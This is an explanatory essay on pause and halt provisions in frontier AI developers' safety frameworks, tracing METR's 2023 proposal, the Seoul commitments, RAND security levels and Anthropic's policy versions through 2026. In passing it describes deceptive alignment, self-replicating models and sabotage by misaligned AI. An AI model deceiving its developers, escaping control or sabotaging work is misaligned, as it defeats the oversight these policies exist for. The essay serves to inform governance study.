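# Pause and halt provisions in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

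## What a halt provision says and where the idea came from

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, publish policies on how they will handle severe risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. These policies are usually called safety frameworks. Most include a halt provision, which states what the company will stop doing, and until when, if a model turns out to be dangerous before the company can contain the danger.

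Suppose a company has finished the main training of a new model, and its testers find that the model can guide a person with a basic science education through making a known biological weapon. Under the company's framework, that ability is a danger threshold, and a model beyond it needs filters that reliably block such requests and security good enough to keep thieves from stealing its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Neither safeguard is ready, and the engineers need two more months. The release is due next week, several hundred employees already use the model to write code, and a larger training run is about to start. A halt provision is meant to settle which of these has to wait.

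That depends on the halt provision, and companies have written very different ones.

### The if-then rules

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has to strengthen its protections. Companies derive their thresholds from threat models, which are plausible ways for a model's abilities to lead to a catastrophe. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) sets its High threshold for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known threats, with the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collected this passage and many like it from twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

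The company evaluates a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold. A careful tester first removes or bypasses the model's trained refusals, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the ability being tested, and someone may later find a prompt that elicits it. Even with refusals removed or bypassed, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The "then" is a set of safeguards. Refusal training, monitoring and restricted access limit what users can get out of the model, and other safeguards protect the weights from theft. METR points out that the first kind depends on the second, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without those limits.

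If the safeguards are ready when the test results come in, the company switches them on and carries on working. The halt provision is for the period before they are ready, which is two months in the example. Some frameworks don't cover that period. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development.

### Six questions to ask of a halt provision

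A reader can work out what a provision commits a developer to by asking six questions. The examples below come from the texts that METR quoted in December 2025.

1. What triggers it? A company may act on a test result, on a forecast, or on the lack of a test. Magic, a Californian developer of coding models, undertook to halt development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous abilities were ready.
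2. What does it stop? G42, an Abu Dhabi company, ties each gap to its own stop: without adequate deployment safeguards it must restrict deployment, and without adequate security it must pause further development.
3. Who decides? At OpenAI the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. An internal advisory group only recommends.
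4. When may work resume? This is the exit condition. Microsoft's pause would last until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", which supplies neither a date nor a test.
5. How firmly is it worded? A company that writes "we will pause" has made a promise. "We would pause" is closer to a prediction about its own conduct, and "we may pause" leaves it free to do as it likes. Nvidia wrote of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", so a reader learns that a brake exists but not when anyone will pull it.
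6. What exceptions does it allow? A company may reserve the right to use substitute measures, or to carry on because a competitor has already released something just as dangerous. The second exception rests on marginal risk, the risk that a developer's model adds to what other developers' models already pose.

A provision's effect depends on both what it covers and how firmly it commits the company. In the two-month case, a company with a firm promise that covers only public release would postpone only next week's launch. If the provision covers release, internal use and training but says only that the company "may" halt them, the company might postpone nothing.

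### The stages at which work can stop

Development has four stages, which overlap in practice. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning (RL) runs follow, in which the model receives a reward for succeeding at tasks. Internal deployment begins when the developer's staff and systems use the model, including for AI research. External deployment makes it available to people outside the company through an app, a paid interface or a download of the weights.

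Release is when outsiders can begin to misuse a model, and companies usually think of it as the dangerous moment, but the model can be stolen earlier. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND on how attackers might steal a model, lists five settings in which a developer has to protect the weights: training, research, internal deployment, a public interface, and installation on another organisation's machines. The first three can come before any customer uses the model. A company that only postpones its launch still has a dangerous model on its servers, and its staff may be using it every day.

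Some risks call for an even earlier stop. METR gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims when observed but secretly pursues others. According to METR, developers can detect and correct this problem only during training, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late.

The frameworks' terms can be ambiguous. "Development" can mean pretraining, RL runs or both, and "deployment" may or may not include the developer's own use. In the two-month case, the whole dispute between the product team and the safety team could depend on whether "deployment" includes that use.

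### METR's proposal of 2023

METR, which was called ARC Evals until December 2023, supplied the general form of these provisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, described a policy in which a developer states what level of AI ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up AI until those protections improve. METR used "scaling" to include fine-tuning, better prompting and new tools as well as larger training runs.

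METR proposed that a good policy would cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The halt provision falls under response, where METR wanted to know whether the developer was prepared to "pause further capability improvements until protective measures are sufficiently improved", and to treat any dangerous model it already had with sufficient caution.

METR worked through a bioweapons example very close to the case above. A developer that could not prevent users from getting help with such weapons would have to refrain from deploying the model, "including internally". A developer that could not secure the weights would have to protect them as well as it could and avoid developing further models with the same abilities until its security was good enough. The company in the two-month case lacks both safeguards, so it would cancel the launch, take the model away from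 its own programmers, and not start the larger training run if that run would produce another such model. METR offered this as a best guess and left out caveats for simplicity. It is still more specific than many later provisions, because it identifies which activities must stop when each safeguard is missing.

The second example concerned models that can acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles without human help. METR was looser here, suggesting that the developer might confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both. For abilities that could lead to human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so quickly bring about such a situation, METR thought adequate protection might need major scientific advances that nobody could schedule. In that case, a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

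METR expected the idea to appeal both to people who think AI could be extremely dangerous, because development would halt when the danger appeared, and to people who think it is too early to worry, because development could continue until then. METR said this would work only if the evaluations were accurate enough. It also admitted that the science of such evaluations was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. Every halt provision triggered by a test result has this weakness, because the provision does not take effect if the tests miss a dangerous ability.

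If careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the world may be no safer, or even less safe. METR therefore proposed an exception. A developer could continue scaling if it believed that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Few companies would want to make that disclosure, which is presumably why METR included it.

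Some readers worried that a promise to pause later would serve as an excuse for not regulating or pausing now. In response, METR revised its text a month after publication. In the revision, METR states that it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient and does not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation. It saw the policies as a first step companies could take by themselves, and as practice for binding rules based on evaluations.

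### The Seoul commitments

Companies took up the idea quickly. The August 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which had conditions for halting development and deployment.

That step came on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at an international AI summit in Seoul that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai. In February 2025 MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported four additions: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list, but according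 to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of commitments in similar language in December 2024.

AGORA's archive of AI governance documents has the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigated them. Paragraph IV covers what happens at those thresholds. In its last sentence, the one people quote, the signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" when no mitigation can be applied that would hold its risks under those thresholds.

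This prohibition has several conditions. The sentence opens with "In the extreme" and covers mitigations that *cannot* be applied. In the two-month case, the company can apply them, but not yet. A lawyer for the company could therefore argue that the sentence does not cover a two-month delay.

The preceding sentence fits the case better. In it, the signatories undertake to set out processes under which they continue development and deployment "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". On that reading, the company has to wait. But it has promised only to write down a process, and its own people assess the remaining risk.

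Each company also sets its own thresholds. Signatories should do this with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and explain how they chose the thresholds. No outside body has to approve them, so a company could set a threshold that its models never reach. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so they don't cover a developer some distance behind the leaders.

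Of the six questions, the Seoul clause is strong on what stops, since it names both development and deployment, but weak on nearly all the others. It leaves the decision to the company and only implies that work may resume once the company judges that the risk is back below the threshold. It does not settle whether "deploy" includes internal use. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons.

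The clause is not legally binding either. The signatories describe the commitments as voluntary. No legislature enacted them, and they provide for no regulator, inspection or penalty. Computer Weekly asked the UK technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU aimed to develop shared risk thresholds in a separate ministerial statement at the same summit, but that aim puts no duty on companies. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks that METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of such documents, counts as addressing severe risks.

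### The RAND security levels

METR wrote of "sufficient" information security, and the Seoul signatories promised "robust" security controls for unreleased weights, but neither word is specific enough for a security team to build to. In 2024, RAND offered a more usable scale of five security levels, graded by the attacker that a system should withstand.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand |
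|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or pick no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the few operations to which they give top priority |

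The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also put in place everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND worked with security experts to draw up a benchmark for each level, a list of measures meant as a rough minimum. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and much less about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

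RAND defines a system at the first four levels as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. A company that had then made SL5 a condition for further training would have committed itself to a pause it could not end on its own.

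## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025: pausing training until safeguards are ready

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR set out its general proposal. METR had advised on the draft. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic wrote in the accompanying announcement that the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's call for such policies, describes this commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

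Anthropic, like METR, used "scaling" to cover better algorithms as well as more computing power, so a pause would stop more than the next big training run.

### How the safety levels led to a pause

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a system that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for Claude 2 and probably the other leading models of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A model belonged at ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

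Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Deployment measures dealt with the risks of using a model, and Anthropic had to have them in place before anyone, including its own staff, used it. Containment measures, mostly about security, dealt with the risks of merely having a model, since someone might steal it. Anthropic promised to have these ready before it trained a model at that level, so the policy could stop training as well as a launch.

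Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, so Anthropic planned to test models during training, each time their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also gives credit for better methods. Anthropic would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests were meant to trigger a warning early, with a sixfold margin of effective compute before the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test would have four times the effective compute by the next, which is still inside the margin. Anthropic would therefore catch it in time and have a little room to keep training while the testers worked.

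If a model triggered a test and the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and analyse the model. If the test turned out to be too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and convene senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, to consider deleting the weights.

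The company in the two-month case would be in that last position. Under version 1.0, it would lock down the weights, cancel the launch, stop its programmers from using the model and postpone the larger training run.

Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers could keep using the models they already had. A company that cannot afford to pause has a strong motive to conclude that its tests were too cautious.

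### The shortfalls of the first year

In October 2024 all of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2 safeguards, so the company had not yet had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. It had, however, been running the tests for a year. That month Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed four shortfalls:

- It finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
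- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without amending the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

None of these shortfalls was a failure to pause, but the last two could have affected whether a pause came in time, because version 1.0 relied on tests to trigger it. Tests that don't draw out a model's full ability may never trigger a pause, and tests without the margin may trigger one only after the model has become dangerous. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal, partly because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, and it had used observation and rough predictions in place of a measured margin. That judgment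 is the company's assessment of itself, though it may well be right for the models of 2024.

Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and it dropped the sixfold margin because the science of evaluation could not support so precise a number. But in both cases it resolved the shortfall by relaxing the requirement it had missed, and one of the two lessons it drew from the review was that its policy needed more flexibility.

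### What version 2.0 changed

The more flexible policy was version 2.0, in force from 15 October 2024. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), "ASL-3" no longer refers to a kind of model, only to a standard of safeguards. Models instead reach capability thresholds, and each threshold has its own required safeguards. There were two:

| Capability threshold in version 2.0 | Required safeguards |
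|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 standards for both deployment and security |
| Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerating AI progress | At least the ASL-3 security standard; Anthropic expected to add stronger security and a case about misaligned goals |

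Version 2.0 dropped autonomous replication from the list. Under version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, and one success in ten tries counted as a pass. Under version 2.0, a similar level of ability in software engineering was only a checkpoint, which would prompt further tests and faster preparation of safeguards but would not trigger the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic explained that it had included the original threshold partly to have *some* threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3. That is a respectable reason, but the change also removed one of the two original triggers for a compulsory pause and replaced it with a much higher threshold, the ability to automate a researcher's work.

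The policy became stricter in another respect. Anthropic now had to argue in a Capability Report that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than rely on fixed tests to set off an alarm. If it could not make that argument, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. If the model needed stronger protections, Anthropic would argue in a second document, the Safeguards Report, that they met the standard. It took the idea from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

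Version 2.0 changed the first response to missing containment measures from pausing training, as in version 1.0, to looking for interim measures that gave the same assurance. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need anything stronger. This is the change that matters most for a halt, but it is not in the changelog's long list of the "most notable changes".

### The six questions for version 2.2

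Anthropic revised the policy twice in early 2025. Version 2.1, of 31 March, added a higher weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two. It also dropped Anthropic's promise to define each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, but Anthropic still had to describe a threshold's safeguards before training a model that reached it. Version 2.2, of 14 May, narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Version 2.2 stayed in force until February 2026, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the last and most developed statement of the original pause rule.

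1. What triggers it? Anthropic determines that a model needs ASL-3 safeguards and cannot put them in place immediately. It may have found the dangerous ability, or it may simply have been unable to rule it out.
2. What does it stop? If Anthropic cannot show that its safeguards meet the standard, it "will restrict model deployment and further scaling". In practice this runs from interim measures to withdrawing the model or deleting its weights, and Anthropic must also pause the pretraining of any model at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security. Deployment includes use by employees, for whom access controls and monitoring may take the place of intensive red-teaming. The position of RL runs is less clear. Version 2.2 has no definition of "scaling", and the only detailed procedure for a training pause is about pretraining.
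3. Who decides? The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on both the model's abilities and the adequacy of the safeguards. If they decide to proceed, they must first share the decision and the reports with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Neither has a vote on the decision.
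4. When may work resume? A withdrawn model may return once Anthropic can meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. Pretraining may resume once the ASL-3 security standard is in place and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient for the new model. Filters against misuse need not be ready for training to continue.
5. How firmly is it worded? Very firmly, by the standards of the field. Anthropic wrote "we will pause training" and "we will not train", with none of the "may" and "would" common elsewhere.
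6. What exceptions does it allow? Interim measures can stand in for the full standard. Anthropic could also amend the policy, and it reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without safeguards.

For the company in the two-month case, version 2.2 is considerably less restrictive than version 1.0. The launch can go ahead next week if the company's engineers can block the model's answers on dangerous biology and move the weights to an isolated network, and if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accept these measures as equal to the full standard. Otherwise, it must wait. The larger training run may begin, but without adequate security it must pause when the new model is as capable as the old one.

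### Amendments and rivals

Because Anthropic could rewrite its policy, its commitment to pause was only as strong as the procedure for making changes. Under version 1.0, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic had to publish them before they took effect. Version 2.2 kept this arrangement, with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposing the changes. Publication made it harder to weaken the policy unnoticed, but Anthropic set no minimum notice period and needed nobody's consent outside the company. It could therefore lawfully and openly change a threshold just before a model reached it.

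The early versions differ sharply in how they treat rivals. In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline against which it measured risk, to avoid a "race to the bottom". If other models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It could envisage loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help in the defence. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

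Version 2.0 had a different footnote, which Anthropic kept word for word in version 2.2. It covers the case where another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. This is the marginal-risk argument, and one careless competitor would be enough for it to apply, even if no rogue state were involved. The conditions are also lighter than those METR had proposed for its own exception. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate, but it would not first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger.

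The footnote doesn't explicitly permit Anthropic to ignore a pause, but if Anthropic lowers the safeguards a model requires to those it already has, the condition for a pause no longer holds. The board would presumably have to approve lowering them, since the footnote belongs to the paragraph on policy changes. The changelog for version 2.0 also omits this change to the policy.

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the rewrite that made delay depend partly on competitors, describes the previous policy as a commitment to acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This fairly describes version 1.0, but from October 2024 onwards the policy included an exception for cases where other developers did not make the same commitment.

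### May 2025: the rule met without a pause

The pause rule came closest to being tested with Claude Opus 4. Its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the weapons threshold to qualify for ASL-2, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 was clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet at some of these tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could rule out a need for ASL-4 but not for ASL-3, and it launched the model with ASL-3 safeguards active. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2.

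The new safeguards included classifiers, separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also had more than a hundred security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

Accounts of the ASL-3 activation for Opus 4 varied. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relayed a TIME report that Opus 4 was the first model to trigger the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, presents the step as a precaution, stating that the company had not determined that the model crossed the threshold and might remove the protections if it concluded that the model had not. Both descriptions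 are defensible, but version 2.2 of the policy treats a model as having crossed the threshold if Anthropic cannot rule that out. Anthropic chose to prepare the safeguards early, but it was obliged to apply them once it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

Most of the time, a pause rule should work by giving a company a reason to build its safeguards early enough that it doesn't have to stop. Anthropic has since called this "forcing function" a past success of its policy. The evidence fits that account, although it doesn't show how much of the work Anthropic would have done anyway, for commercial or other reasons. It also doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if it had a finished model and a launch date but its safeguards were two months late. Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards met the standard, while admitting that its first implementation would "almost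 certainly not be perfect".

The other threshold was becoming harder to apply by the time the policy ended. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling out that ability with confidence was increasingly difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic could have proceeded without a pause here too, because crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which it had already activated, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

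## Anthropic's policy since February 2026: delay under stated conditions

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after its judgement on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its whole policy. It now promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors have built and how well they control it. The old policy promised a pause whenever a model became too capable for its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem in which several developers create the risk and none can reduce it alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others went on training and releasing models with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe than if nobody had stopped.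 Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

METR had the same worry in 2023 and proposed an exception that a company would be embarrassed to use. Anthropic instead made its competitors' conduct part of the ordinary rule.

### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It lists both for four kinds of danger: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic will promote the recommendations through example, research and lobbying, but it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

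For known weapons, the plan and the recommendation are nearly the same. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better, and it expects to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee this.

For automated research, Anthropic's recommendation to developers and its own plan are far apart. It recommends that a developer at this level make a strong argument on three points: that even state-backed users or thieves could not use the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely, that the same holds for insiders with the fullest access, including the chief executive, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. The first point would probably require security at about RAND's SL4. Anthropic's own plan consists of ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work that AI systems check for problems, regular alignment assessments, better internal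 testing of its filters, and published reports on all of these. Anthropic could complete all of these projects and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets dates for the plans, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one success. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for doing so. It reported reaching the goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of the 1 January 2027 deadline. If it had missed the deadline, it would have had to discuss the failure in its next Risk Report, the assessment it publishes every three to six months, but it would not have had to stop anything.

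### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. The wording of the three scenarios has not changed since February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets them out as follows.

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic delays | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Development and deployment, as needed | Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
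| Competitors with strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Development and deployment of its own highly capable models, as needed | Anthropic matches or exceeds those competitors' reduction of risk, as far as it can tell |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar effort or less | Not necessarily anything; it must make a significant effort to catch up | Not applicable |

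In the first scenario, Anthropic may end the delay because it has contained the risk or because a competitor has caught up. Only the first reason concerns safety. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that nobody else is close before it must begin a delay, but it can resume once it no longer believes that its lead is significant. Version 2.2 favoured stopping when Anthropic was uncertain about a model, whereas the current policy favours continuing when it is uncertain about competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

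The second scenario is an attempt at conditional cooperation, in which Anthropic will be as careful as its competitors if all of them are careful. A single careless competitor at the frontier releases Anthropic from the promise. The clause would also do little if every company adopted it. If two developers had highly capable models and neither had adequate safeguards, neither would have a duty to delay, because the other would lack strong safety measures.

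Neither promise covers the case where a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic gave that case as its reason for the rewrite, so the omission is deliberate.

Anthropic doesn't define "development" or "deployment" in the appendix. Elsewhere in the policy, it refers to models being "internally deployed", which suggests that a delay could also cover use by its own staff. But the words "as needed" let Anthropic choose which activities to stop.

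### What "highly capable" means

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research and development. Version 3.0 set that threshold as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice, in April and July, and a model can now meet it in two ways.

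One is that Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a dramatic acceleration of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

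Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain in all. Because these gains multiply, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

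In the July revision, Anthropic decided that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress were drying up, so that the overall pace stayed level. Its reason was that the slowdown elsewhere might go on offsetting the help from AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

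### When the rule applies

Suppose Anthropic's next model could replace all of its researchers, Anthropic cannot show that its security would keep out a state-backed thief, and it has clear evidence that its nearest competitor is eighteen months behind. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If the competitor unexpectedly catches up after four months, Anthropic may resume without improving its security.

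If the model and the security stay the same but the competitor is six weeks behind and has poor safeguards, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not clearly in the lead and not every competitor has contained the risk. Anthropic's model is no less dangerous than in the previous case, and the competitor will soon have a similarly dangerous one.

Appendix A would not require the company in the two-month case to delay, because helping a novice with a known biological weapon doesn't make a model "highly capable". If the company followed version 3.4, it would probably still have to delay its launch, because Anthropic commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections, including filters, or better ones. But version 3.4 has no specific rule that would stop the company's programmers from using the model or halt the larger training run, whereas version 1.0 would have stopped both.

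### Who decides, and when the board must agree

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the "ultimate determination", which used to be whether the safeguards met a set standard. They now approve a Risk Report, in which Anthropic explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and they decide on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then share the report and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

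Anthropic must meet further requirements if it relies on a marginal-risk argument, meaning that it considers the industry-wide risk high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small. It must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits will come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

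This is stronger than version 2.2, under which neither body had a vote on such decisions. But someone must judge when a role is major, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people the approval is meant to check. Anthropic can also start using a model internally between reports and account for the decision in the next one, so the two bodies might be approving a use that has already begun.

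It is also unclear how far the Trust could resist Anthropic's founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

### Freedom to pause in other cases

The appendix to version 3.0 could be read as a complete list of the circumstances in which Anthropic would delay. In version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may take precautions in other circumstances, including not training or not deploying a model. It also said it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no scenario applies, which is not a commitment to pause. Anthropic described the change as mostly a clarification, which is fair because a company can always pause, whether or not its policy says so.

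Version 3.2, of 29 April, let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, mainly changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 followed in July, and on 12 November the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page was a Risk Report from August, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic is considering another update to the policy, to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

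Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader statement outside the policy in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes that AI can be built safely, but adds in a parenthesis that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the closest Anthropic now comes to an unconditional promise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why he would find out in time if he were wrong.

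### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment nine months later. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses the company of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

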